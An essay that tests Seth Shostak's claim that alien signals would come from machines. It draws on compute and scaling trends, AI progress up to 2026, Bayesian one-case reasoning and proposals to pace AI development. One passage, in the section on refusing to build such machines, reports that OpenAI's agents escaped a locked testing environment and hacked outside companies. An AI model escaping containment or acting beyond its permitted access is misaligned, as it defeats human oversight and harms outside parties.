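*L* is the loss and *C* is the total computation used in training. The formula applies if the developer divides that computation well between a bigger model and more text. Doubling the computation reduces the loss by about 3 per cent, and multiplying it by ten reduces the loss by about 11 per cent. The gains are small for the money, but they were consistent over many powers of ten. A company could therefore spend a hundred times as much on a model and know in advance roughly what loss it would get.

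This made only part of the problem solvable by routine work instead of insight, because nobody could say in advance what loss a model would need to reach to write a sound legal brief, prove a theorem, or think. The rule predicts how well a model will predict text, but forecasters still have to guess what else the model will be able to do.

It also shows that Shostak's chart measures the wrong quantity, or at least not the only one that matters. The chart shows operations per second, while Kaplan's rule concerns the total number of operations in training. OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Roadrunner, running flat out, would have needed more than 600 years. So even if somebody had handed the staff at Los Alamos the right program in 2008, they couldn't have trained it. (A brain running at Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> gets through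 about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the age of 32, a twentieth as many, so people still learn much more efficiently.)

Machine learning weakens both arguments that apply over centuries. Developers got useful software without the deep understanding of human cognition that Allen and Greaves thought they would need. Lanier's rule about fast-changing parts fails for neural networks, because a few months of training can turn random values into a system that writes working code. Lanier had mocked colleagues who imagined that a neural network running on Linux might grow until it had an insight, and AI companies now run very large neural networks, mostly on Linux.

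### Who paid for the computing?

None of this shows that Moore's law was responsible, because developers can increase training computation by using more chips or running them for longer, as well as by using faster chips. Epoch AI measured all three for leading models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold, and training time 1.53-fold. Together they raised training computation about 4.2-fold a year. This is somewhat more than the product of the three figures because Epoch AI lacks some of the data for many models.

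Because these factors multiply, a fair comparison of their contributions uses logarithms. On that basis, faster chips account for about 27 per cent of the growth, more chips for 41 per cent and longer runs for 33 per cent.

Even 27 per cent overstates the contribution of Moore's law, because the faster chips also cost more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The computation a dollar buys has therefore grown 1.4-fold a year. By that reckoning, spending accounts for 78 per cent of the growth and cheaper computing for 22 per cent.

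Over the whole period, training computation rose about 10,000-fold because companies spent roughly 1,300 times as much on a training run and each dollar bought roughly eight times as much computation. If budgets had stayed at their 2020 level, developers would have had to wait until the mid-2040s for the computation they use now.

Sales figures give a similar result. Epoch AI's data show that quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so spending again accounts for three quarters of the growth in computing power. The two contribute about equally if the count begins at the start of 2024, because that leaves out most of the rush of spending that followed ChatGPT but includes the jump in performance from Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

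Growth has slowed since that rush. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. The nine-month doubling time is still half of Shostak's 18 months. If performance per dollar has kept growing at its recent 49 per cent a year, buyers must be increasing their spending by about two thirds every year to account for the remaining growth.

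According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the biggest AI supercomputers contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The SETI Institute couldn't raise $35 million for its remaining dishes, an amount Anthropic spends in about eight hours at the 2026 rate.

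Shostak pictured a desktop thinking machine that an office could afford. He could not have predicted from Moore's law that investors would first pay for machines the size of warehouses. His hardware argument depended on someone wanting thinking machines badly enough. The remark about the next guy in his 2001 interview explains the AI boom better than Moravec's graph.

### The programmers kept up

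The remaining source of growth is better algorithms, the subject of Shostak's condition. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. Researchers multiply this gain by the growth in computation itself to get the growth in "effective computation", which has been about fifteenfold a year.

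| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth in effective computation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher spending on training | 3.5 | 46% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 41% |
| More computing per dollar | 1.4 | 13% |

On these figures, programmers contributed about three times as much as falling computing costs, which are all that Moore's law covers in Shostak's loose sense. The share of cheaper computing is 15 per cent if the factor for algorithms is two rather than three, and 10 per cent if it is six. The two contributions aren't fully separate, since researchers need a lot of computing to find out which algorithms work. The figures also leave out the decades of cheaper chips that made neural networks practical.

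Some of the algorithmic gains are easy to see. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Part of this gain comes from hardware, because reasoning models use more computing when they answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits careful pruning of training data for the performance of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests despite being nearly 90 times smaller.

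Can any of this continue for as long as Shostak's argument might need? Longer training runs can't. A company that wants a model ready by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. If a run lasts *d* years, and chips and methods together improve at a rate *g*, the result is proportional to *d* × e<sup>−*gd*</sup>, which is largest when *d* is 1/*g*. Epoch AI uses a factor of 3 a year for algorithms and 1.35 for hardware:

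$$d = \frac{1}{\ln(3 \times 1.35)} \approx 0.71 \text{ years}$$

That is about eight and a half months. Training times have been growing 1.4-fold a year and should reach this limit around 2027.

Spending will hit a limit too, though a much higher one. If the cost of a training run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 trillion in a little over nine years, which is close to the world's annual economic output. Long before that, investors would stop paying unless AI brought in enough money to justify the expense.

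A slowdown of this kind would make many forecasts for the 2030s wrong, but it would barely affect Shostak's. Suppose spending stops growing, algorithms stop improving, and the computing that a dollar buys doubles only once every ten years. Another 10,000-fold increase, as large as the one since 2020, would then take 133 years, until about 2159, some 260 years after the first radios. Thinking machines would arrive more than a few hundred years after radio only if progress stopped completely or if they needed some ability that no amount of training can produce.

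### Do the machines of 2026 think?

At Caltech, Shostak said that once a desktop computer had as much power as the whole human species, he would turn the keyboard around and tell it, "OK, you type." Desktops have not reached that power, but anyone with a laptop can already have a computer write for them. The computer that does the writing is in a data centre.

AI systems in late 2026 do much more than type. Agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann stated it.

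That proof undermines the distinction between grind and insight, at least as an objection to Shostak. Armstrong and colleagues chose the hypothesis as a prime example of a problem that resources alone can't solve, but AI systems that companies built largely with resources later helped to prove it. Their point about dates still holds, because nobody in 2014 could have used a curve of computing power to predict that the proof would come in 2026.

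Mathematicians have taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI found that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17 per cent of preprints acknowledge using language models. Researchers don't always disclose that they used AI, so the true figures are probably higher, and some of the rise may come from more of them disclosing it.

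The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 is a good checklist for judging progress toward thinking machines. Machines now use language, form concepts well enough to use them in new problems, and solve problems that were once reserved for humans. They have also begun to help improve themselves. This took about seventy years, far longer than the summer the Dartmouth group had planned, but it fits well with Shostak's prediction of "a few hundred years".

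Today's AI systems meet one of Shostak's standards for a thinking machine but not another. They can beat most people on an IQ test, so by the standard IFLScience quotes, the radio-to-AI interval on Earth is already over and lasted at most 126 years. They are also more versatile than Deep Blue, since one system can write software, discuss a contract and work on a proof. But they fall short of the standard in his January 2016 essay, which requires a machine that can do the thinking for any white-collar job, including the top ones.

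Autonomy is one reason. Even when a task takes a day, somebody else chooses it, describes it and checks the result. The head of a company or a hospital works for years towards changing aims and has to notice for herself when a plan has gone wrong. No AI system yet does that reliably without supervision.

Machines don't yet design their successors by themselves either, though they take a growing part in the work. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the work coding agents do for OpenAI's own researchers has recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last, since it would multiply the value by 4,096 in a year. In 2016, Shostak described a process in which each machine designs the next. At present, people still choose the research goals, judge many of the results and decide which model to train.

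Epoch AI finds that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Shostak's 2010 paper allows five years for machines to overtake all of humanity, which is enough time for only two rounds of construction, one after the other. Better algorithms could bring faster progress on existing chips, and most of any explosive improvement would have to come from them.

Machines also have not replaced humans or begun to run the planet. But the interval that begins with radio ends with the first thinking machine, even if that machine only answers e-mail and never designs a successor. Of the three missing pieces, only autonomy affects whether a machine can do any white-collar job, which is Shostak's stricter standard for the end of the interval.

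By that standard the interval is at least 126 years and still growing. It would have to last roughly another two centuries to count against Shostak's argument. Anyone who expects such a delay has to explain what would cause it, given how far machines have come in the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop.

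## Can Earth's single case support a rule for other societies?

Humans will probably have thinking machines within a few hundred years of their first radios, if they don't have them already. But Shostak's claim covers every society that builds radios, and Earth is his only example.

Shostak sometimes acknowledges that he is generalizing from Earth alone, as when he adds "at least if we're any example" in the remark that Marketplace reprinted. At other times he leaves the hedge out. The Kurzweil Library's *Astronomer Seeks ET Machines* (2010) quotes him on what happens "once any society invents the technology" to contact the cosmos, and he told Popular Science that the step from radio to computers is "a hard arc to avoid". In HotAir's *What if the aliens we're looking for are AI?* (2016), he says that if humans can develop AI within a couple of hundred years of radio, then aliens whose signals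 reach us have probably passed that stage already. This argument doesn't explain why aliens would follow the same timeline as humans.

Even with his hedge, Shostak has to assume that Earth is typical and that most societies with radio take roughly as long as we do to build thinking machines. He acknowledges this assumption by hedging, but the hedge is not evidence for it.

Astronomers often justify this kind of assumption with the Copernican principle, which holds that Earth has no special place in the universe. Shostak uses it in his Caltech alumni essay, where he says that the belief that we are alone "smacks of the self-importance" people had before Copernicus. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) gives a strong and a much weaker version of the principle. The strong version, the principle of mediocrity, is that without other information, we are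 more likely to be in a typical situation than a rare one. The weak version is only that the physical processes that produced us have some chance of happening elsewhere. This is hard to dispute, and in a large enough universe it may be enough to let Shostak expect one society whose machines spread between the stars, but a rule about most societies needs the strong version.

Assuming that our case is typical is also harder to justify in history than in astronomy. We can compare the Sun with billions of other stars and see that it is fairly ordinary, but we have no other planet's inventions to compare with the dates of Earth's. *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* (2024) concedes that extrapolating from one data point is not mathematically justifiable in itself, even though astrobiologists have little choice but to do it.

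### The same physics and the same arithmetic

Shostak can make a stronger argument than an appeal to Copernicus, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere and calculation is useful everywhere. In *Imagining the Alien*, Djorgovski (2025) harshly criticizes most human ideas of aliens but allows that mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be universal. If so, any society that builds radios has the same electrons and semiconductors to work with as we do.

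Shostak doesn't explain why radio might lead to computers, but the history of their components helps explain it. Engineers developed the vacuum tube to detect and amplify radio signals, but a tube can also act as a fast switch, and the American computer ENIAC, finished in 1945, contained about 18,000 of them. A telephone company's laboratory later developed the transistor while looking for a better amplifier. A society with good radios therefore already makes the main component of a computer, and it presumably has uses for faster calculation in astronomy, gunnery and tax collection.

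Earth offers a small test of this step. In the early 1940s, Konrad Zuse in Berlin, codebreaking engineers in Britain and a US Army project in Philadelphia each built a computer, with little or no knowledge of one another. This suggests that computers are fairly easy to invent once the parts exist. People also tried to make computers think soon afterward. Popular Science dates the first neural network to 1954. But the three teams shared a scientific education, an industrial economy and a world war, so they are far from being three independent cases. Nobody invented radio without relying on other people's physics, whereas several peoples invented farming independently.

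Physics also determines what a society can build, but not when. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s, decades before radio, but nobody finished it. An author in The Conversation who, like Shostak, expects alien intelligence to be artificial thinks intelligence and technology are highly unlikely to progress elsewhere as they have here. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), a SETI paper, assumes exponential technological growth in other civilisations in its model, but acknowledges that social inertia, politics and physical limits would complicate this growth.

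Suppose a society's economy is a thousandth the size of ours, so that it can afford only a thousandth of the computing. If the price-performance of its computers doubles every two years, it reaches our present level after ten doublings, or 20 years. If doubling takes ten years, it needs a century. Exponential growth makes even a large handicap look small, as it did with the estimates of a brain. But an economy that size produces only about $100 billion a year, and a leading chip factory costs $20 billion or more. The society might never build one, and then the doubling would never begin.

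Technological progress on Earth has also depended on employing many more researchers to make up for falling productivity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. A society with a small or shrinking population could not keep adding researchers for long.

Fisher and Severini's main argument concerns the idea of inevitability. They find that people who expect AI to transform society rely on assumptions about how history works at least as much as on technical knowledge. One of their examples is Henry Adams, an American historian who noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and turned this into a general law of acceleration. By 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams was right that the pace would pick up, but he mistook a trend in one society for a law of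 motion. The phrase "a hard arc to avoid" invites the same mistake, though the qualifier "at least if we're any example" does not.

### What can one case show?

One case is still better than none, and a simple model illustrates roughly how much better, though nobody knows whether its assumptions hold.

Suppose every society has the same constant chance per year of building its first thinking machine after it invents radio. The time from radio to thinking machine then follows an exponential distribution whose mean is the same for all societies but unknown to us. Before looking at Earth, we give the mean a log-uniform prior, which treats a mean between 100 and 1,000 years as just as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. We then observe a single interval of *t* years on Earth.

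The algebra is easiest with the yearly rate *λ*, which is one divided by the mean. Multiplying the prior, 1/*λ*, by the probability of the observed interval gives the updated distribution for *λ*. Averaging another society's chance of taking longer than *x* years over that distribution gives the answer:

$$p(\lambda \mid t) \propto \frac{1}{\lambda} \times \lambda e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-\lambda t}, \quad \text{so} \quad p(\lambda \mid t) = t\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

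$$P(\text{longer than } x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda x}\, t\,e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

If today's AI systems count as thinking machines, Earth's interval between radio and thinking machines is about 130 years. The other rows of the table cover the cases where thinking machines arrive in 2100 or in 2250, the latest date Shostak has given.

| Earth's interval | Chance another society takes over 300 years | Over 500 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
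|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 years | 30% | 21% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 200 years | 40% | 29% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 350 years | 54% | 41% | 26% | 3.4% |

If "a few hundred" years means at most 350, and the interval between radio and thinking machines on Earth is 130 years, another society with radio has a 73 per cent chance of building thinking machines within that limit. Earth's single case therefore supports the claim that such a society will "probably" do so, but not that "any society" will.

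The result holds only if Earth's interval has ended. Under Shostak's stricter standard, a machine that can do any white-collar job, we know only that the interval is longer than 126 years. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) face the same problem in *Contact Inequality*, which considers how long a society gives off detectable signs of technology. Humans still give them off, so Earth supplies only a minimum. A minimum can't rule out an enormous mean, so the calculation works only if someone first sets an upper limit on the mean. If that limit is high, the expected mean is about a third of it, so the estimate depends mostly on the limit the forecaster chose.

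If we keep the log-uniform prior, assume only that Earth's interval exceeds 130 years, and cap the mean at a million years, the chance that another society takes more than 500 years rises from 21 to 81 per cent. The chance that it takes more than 10,000 years rises from 1 to 48 per cent. With a cap of 10,000 years, the two figures are 60 and 6 per cent. Unlike a completed interval, an unfinished one is nearly useless unless we add what we know about the state of AI. Someone convinced by recent progress that thinking machines will arrive by 2100 can reasonably use the 200-year row.

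The choice of prior matters a good deal too. If the prior is proportional to the mean raised to the power −*k*, the result becomes:

$$P(\text{longer than } x) = \left(\frac{t}{t+x}\right)^{k}$$

The log-uniform prior has *k* = 1. Kipping and colleagues use *k* = ½, which gives long averages more weight and raises the chance of exceeding 500 years from 21 to 45 per cent, and of exceeding 10,000 years from 1 to 11 per cent. They derive their prior from a standard rule of the statistician Harold Jeffreys, although for exponential lifetimes that rule ordinarily gives the log-uniform prior. Treating every yearly rate as equally likely means *k* = 2, which gives a 4 per cent chance of exceeding 500 years. The choice of prior can therefore change the answer by a factor of ten without any new evidence. *The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal* (2021) criticises Spiegel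 and Turner's well-known analysis of how readily life begins for much the same sensitivity to the choice of prior.

The exponential shape implies that a society could build a thinking machine the year after its first radio, which is absurd. Kipping and colleagues defend the shape for lifetimes by showing that it fits the survival of families in the fossil record quite well, but nobody has a comparable record of inventions. The shape also fixes how much the interval varies between societies, and a single case gives some idea of the average but none of the spread. We could learn nearly everything we want to know from Earth's 130 years if all the intervals were close to some typical value, but very little if they ranged from decades to millions of years.

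The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule of the form *t*/(*t* + *x*) in 1993 for predicting how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted already, assuming that we are not observing it at a special time. Applied to Earth's own wait for a machine that can do any white-collar job, his rule gives a 39 per cent chance of at least another 200 years, but this ignores everything known about AI. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's rule, points out that the assumption suits only some cases. It doesn't suit a human lifespan, for instance, because the date of birth affects how long a person can expect to live. A formula based on one case is suitable only when nothing else is known. We know some of the reasons why Earth's interval was short, such as cheap silicon, large markets and rival governments, so it would be more useful to ask how common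 those are.

### Which societies contain the observers?

Earth is also not a random sample from a list of planets, since it is our example only because we live on it, and any inference from it has to allow for that.

Our own existence can't tell us how many other societies exist, because any self-aware being lives in a galaxy where intelligence has arisen at least once, however rare it is. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) shows this mathematically and describes it as an "abject failure" of the Copernican principle. The interval between radio and AI doesn't have this problem. People can live in a society that takes 100 years to build thinking machines or in one that takes 100,000, so our position near the short end is informative about how long other societies take.

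But slow societies contain more people. If populations are similar, a society that stays biological for 10,000 years after radio has about a hundred times as many biological inhabitants over that period as one that stays biological for 100 years. Someone chosen at random from all of them would probably live in a slow society. By this reasoning, our interval is likely to be longer than average and most other societies are faster than ours, so observer selection favours Shostak's argument.

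Kipping and colleagues apply the same mathematics to detection. Someone might notice a long-lived society because it is around for longer, and they find that weighting for this doubles the mean lifetime. The same effect makes slow societies easier to detect, which matters for whether a signal would come from a machine. In the one-case model, the correction squares the chance that another society takes longer than a given time. The chance that it takes more than 500 years falls from 21 per cent to 4 per cent, and the chance of more than 10,000 years falls from about 1 per cent to 0.02 per cent.

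This is the largest correction that the argument can justify. It assumes that everyone who lives between radio and thinking machines counts equally as a possible observer. But the calculation needs a completed interval, and only people alive at the end of one can measure it. Every society reaches that point only once, however long it takes. If only those people count, slow societies gain no advantage from their longer intervals, and the correction disappears. Philosophers have argued for decades about whom to count in problems like this. Neither answer weakens Shostak's argument, because the correction supports it if it applies at all.

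### The cosmic mirror

The historian of science Rebecca Charbonneau raises a different objection, about why people find machine aliens plausible. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Physics Today, 2024), she argues that SETI scientists project the hopes and fears of their own time onto aliens.

Charbonneau's best examples come from the Cold War. Frank Drake included the lifetime of civilisations in his equation in 1961, less than a year before the Cuban missile crisis. At the first American-Soviet conference on SETI, in 1971, the astronomer James Elliot suggested that the two countries combine their nuclear weapons into one huge explosion far from Earth, which would have disarmed them and produced X-rays that aliens might detect. By 2022, when people were more worried about the environment, a SETI symposium included talks on how to find industrial pollution in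 the atmospheres of other planets. Charbonneau places Shostak's claim about AI in this series, and sees a "troubling determinism" in SETI that may hinder clear thinking about life elsewhere.

Djorgovski cites earlier mistaken claims about Mars. The irrigation canals that Percival Lowell mapped there turned out to be an optical illusion. When radio was new, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had picked up signals from Mars, and Marconi believed the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. But the frequencies they were studying can't pass through Earth's upper atmosphere.

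These episodes explain quite well why the idea of machine aliens appeals to people surrounded by news about machines. The timing is a slightly imperfect fit, because the idea is decades older than the present AI boom, as Dick's history shows. But AI researchers also made bold promises in the 1960s, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov the year before Shostak's 1998 book came out.

Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. Lowell was wrong because Mars has no canals, as spacecraft eventually confirmed, not because he lived in an age of canal building. Pollution may well be a good sign of alien industry even though people worried about pollution thought of it. If machine intelligence usually does follow radio, the first people in any society to suspect so will be those starting to build it, and they will look just like people who are projecting their own situation onto others.

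Charbonneau also writes that we know nothing about how other technological societies progress. This challenges the assumption that Earth is typical, and the one-case calculation is about the best answer anyone can give. The assumption that aliens use radio comes from the same single case, but Charbonneau thinks it would be wrong to dismiss SETI on these grounds. A radio search can succeed even if only a few societies resemble ours, while Shostak's rule requires that most of them do.

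### Could a society refuse to build them?

Differences in money or population might delay thinking machines. A society could also decide it doesn't want them, and in 2026 some people building AI on Earth began asking for the means to slow down.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories want "the option to buy time" but say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least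 two outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

The prisoner's dilemma in that headline formalizes Shostak's remark about the next guy. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but each does better by speeding up, whatever the others do. Fisher and Severini add that believing AI is inevitable strengthens this pressure, because people who believe it want to build it first. So the move from radio to thinking machines may be hard to avoid partly because people expect it.

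Current proposals to slow AI development would not come close to adding centuries to the gap between radio and thinking machines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legal speed limits on AI that builds better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to develop the next one. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers stopping or pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version. If a hundred successive models each waited 90 days, the total delay would be about 25 years. A thinking machine due in 2100 would then arrive in 2125, 225 years after the first radios.

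Some people advocate longer halts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers are confident that they can resume without risking catastrophe, which it says could take decades. Even after a fifty-year halt, thinking machines could still be built by 2250, Shostak's outer limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement with no fixed end that would halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead safely. If development never became safe, the halt would be permanent, and Earth would be a counterexample to Shostak's rule.

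To have that effect, a ban starting now would have to last at least 224 years. The treaty against biological weapons took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale for more than fifteen years. A ban on thinking machines would also get harder to enforce as computing got cheaper. If price-performance doubles every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $1,000 in 40 years. If algorithms also keep improving at their recent rate, that drop will take less than ten years. A lasting ban would therefore have to cover chips and research as well as finished machines, which would come close to banning most of computer science.

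Other societies might find it easier to hold off on building thinking machines. A planet with a single government has no rival to race against, and its rulers might see the machines mainly as a threat to themselves. MacGowan and Ordway had a similar concern in 1966 when they suggested keeping automata deliberately stupid. Competition between companies and countries has driven much of the spending on Earth, so a society without it might not hurry to build such machines.

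A few societies that never build thinking machines wouldn't overturn Shostak's rule, but we can't tell from Earth alone whether such societies are rare. The one-case model leaves them out because it assumes that every society builds thinking machines eventually. If some fraction never do, and we begin with no idea what that fraction is, we can use a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession. It gives a two-thirds chance of another success after one success in one trial. Multiplying that by the 73 per cent chance of finishing within 350 years gives 49 per cent. On Earth's evidence alone, then, there is a roughly even chance that another society with radio builds thinking machines within a few hundred years. This estimate counts today's AI systems as thinking machines.

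## If the interval is short, would a signal come from machines?

Even if Shostak is right that most societies with radio build thinking machines within a few hundred years, a signal could still come from the makers. They have those few hundred years to broadcast, and their machines may never transmit. Machines are the more likely senders only if they transmit for much longer than their makers did, or from many more places.

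Shostak expects the interval between radio and thinking machines to be short, and he expects a signal to come from machines. The cosmologist Martin Rees, in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), also thinks we would be very unlikely to catch aliens in the "brief sliver of time" when they were still organic. Dick and Schneider hold similar views.

### Why machines might last

According to *ET machines sought by astronomer*, Shostak's 2010 paper treats intelligent machines as in a sense immortal, or at least indefinitely repairable. A machine that can replace any of its parts need not age, and it can also leave its planet. "Planets are dangerous for machines," Shostak told Popular Science, because they have earthquakes and eruptions and their stars grow old. He also describes a "winner take all" outcome, in which the first machines in the galaxy may stay ahead of everyone who comes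 later, since machines can redesign themselves so quickly.

These are good reasons to think that machines could last a very long time, but they don't show that machines would. The computers humans have built so far have not lasted long. Los Alamos switched off Roadrunner, its record-breaking supercomputer of 2008, after less than five years. It still worked, but newer computers did more with the same electricity. Shostak would reply, fairly, that the line of machines continues even when each model is scrapped. But a line that keeps redesigning itself also has many chances to make a fatal mistake, and being repairable doesn't protect it from war or loss of interest.

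If the risk of falling silent is the same every year, it must be one in a million per year for machines to have a mean lifetime of a million years. Nobody has any evidence about whether machines could achieve a risk that low.

### Who is on the air?

A simple model shows how much depends on these guesses. Suppose new societies appear at a steady rate. As in the Drake equation, the number on the air at any moment is that rate multiplied by the average number of years each one transmits. The rate is the same for the makers and for their machines, so it cancels out, and the biological share of the societies on the air is:

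$$\text{biological share} = \frac{B}{B + pM}$$

*B* is the mean length of the biological radio phase, *M* is the mean length of the machine phase, and *p* is the fraction of societies whose machines transmit. The values in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumptions | *B* (years) | *pM* (years) | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines last a million years, and a tenth of societies have machines that transmit | 300 | 100,000 | 0.3% |
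| The same, but one society in 100 never builds machines and transmits for a million years | About 10,300 | About 99,000 | About 9% |
| Machines last only 1,000 years, and a tenth of societies have machines that transmit | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Machines last a million years, but only one society in 10,000 has machines that transmit | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Machines are silent | 300 | 0 | 100% |

The first row strongly supports Shostak. Even if nine in ten machine societies never transmit, those that do outnumber their transmitting makers by more than 300 to one. Machines are the majority of transmitters whenever *pM* is greater than *B*, so if they last a million years, only three societies in 10,000 need to have machines that transmit.

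In the second row, 99 societies in 100 still have a biological phase of 300 years, but the hundredth transmits for 3,300 times as long as each of the others, which raises the biological share about thirtyfold. The share depends on the mean length of the biological phase, and a few long exceptions can raise that mean far above Shostak's "few hundred years," which describes a typical society.

The one-case calculation has the same feature. If Earth's interval is 130 years, half of all other societies take less than 130 years, but the mean is about 1,160 years even if we cap every biological phase at a million years. With that mean, the biological share in the first row is 1.1 per cent, so the machine share would still be far larger.

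A few exceptions can matter just as much among machines. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) simulated a million signs of technology at random places within 1,000 light-years of Earth. The signs lasted up to a billion years, with every order of magnitude of duration equally likely, and the study kept only those detectable from Earth today. Nearly all of these were very old, with a median age of more than 100 million years.

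They then tried a model in which a civilisation's risk of ending grows during its first thousand years, stays constant until it is 10,000 years old, and falls after that. The median duration was only about 800 years, but about one signature in a hundred lasted more than a million years. Because of these long-lived signatures, about 30,000 signatures over the history of the galaxy would be enough for one to be detectable now within 1,000 light-years. If every signature lasted 1,000 years, it would take about six million.

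This supports Shostak's argument only if the long-lived exceptions are machines. Balbi and Ćirković suggest the passage from organic to artificial life as one reason the risk might fall, but they assume this decline rather than derive it. They also warn that their simulations describe what we would detect if long-lived signatures exist, and possibly none do.

Kipping and colleagues illustrate the same effect with an old forest. Trees that reach 1,000 years might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow there but 10 per cent of those standing when a visitor walks through. They conclude that first contact will probably be with an intelligence older than ours, as long as mean lifetimes could be at least 2.7 times our own age so far. That is a modest condition. However, an older society isn't necessarily a mechanical one, because a biological society that has kept its radios for 10,000 years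 would also count as older.

There is also a reason to doubt large values of *M*. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) argues that a transmitter uses more energy the longer it runs, so we shouldn't expect long-lived signatures of this kind to be as common as short-lived ones. This need not weaken Shostak's argument much. If million-year transmitters were built a thousand times less often than thousand-year ones, equal numbers of each would still be on the air at any given time.

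A long-lived signal also needn't come from anything that thinks. Balbi and Ćirković point out that a signature can outlast its makers, as the pyramids have outlasted ancient Egypt. A society might leave an automatic beacon in a stable orbit and die out soon afterwards. Astronomers who found the beacon would have detected a machine, but perhaps one with no intelligence, whereas Shostak's claim is about machines that have taken over from their makers.

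Another difficulty is that Shostak himself doubts advanced aliens would care about us. He told Popular Science that contacting us would be like putting up a sign in his yard reading "attention all ants". If machines have that little interest in us, they won't send us messages, and *p* depends on signals they send for other reasons, which may be weak or aimed elsewhere. But the model counts each society only once. If one society's machines settle around 1,000 stars and transmit from all of them, *pM* should be 1,000 times larger.

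### Where would Shostak look?

Shostak would search galactic centres, hot stars, black holes, neutron stars and cold, dark Bok globules, according to BBC News' *Alien hunters 'should look for artificial intelligence'*.

He thinks the globules might be the machines' version of a habitable zone. The physics is sound. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the computer's temperature, so a machine at ten degrees above absolute zero could in principle erase almost thirty times as many bits with the same energy as one at room temperature. But the dust that keeps a globule cold also shuts out starlight, so a machine there would have to bring its fuel. The hottest stars and the coldest clouds are on the same list, which shows how little anyone knows about what the machines would want most.

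One advantage of hot stars as targets is that a signal from one would be evidence about what sent it. The hottest burn out within a few million years, while life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a radio. A transmitter beside such a star would almost certainly have come from somewhere else, and whoever made the journey was probably either a machine or very good at keeping living things alive in space. We could infer much less about the sender of a signal from a planet like ours, because the makers and their machines could both be living there.

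In practice, nobody is searching for machines in particular. Shostak told Popular Science that there was no such effort because "no one knows quite how to find that". Paoletta, in *SETI Astronomer Says Alien Robots Could Be Hiding In Space*, quotes him calling the choice of where to point the antennas "a very hard problem", since the machines could be "just hanging out in space". (Breakthrough Listen published a first search near the centre of our own galaxy in 2021, so observers have at least pointed a telescope at one of his places.)

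Planets with liquid water give observers a small set of targets and a reason for choosing them. But if machines can live anywhere, the theory that they are in the majority barely helps observers find them. That is probably why Shostak asked for only a few per cent of the telescope time.

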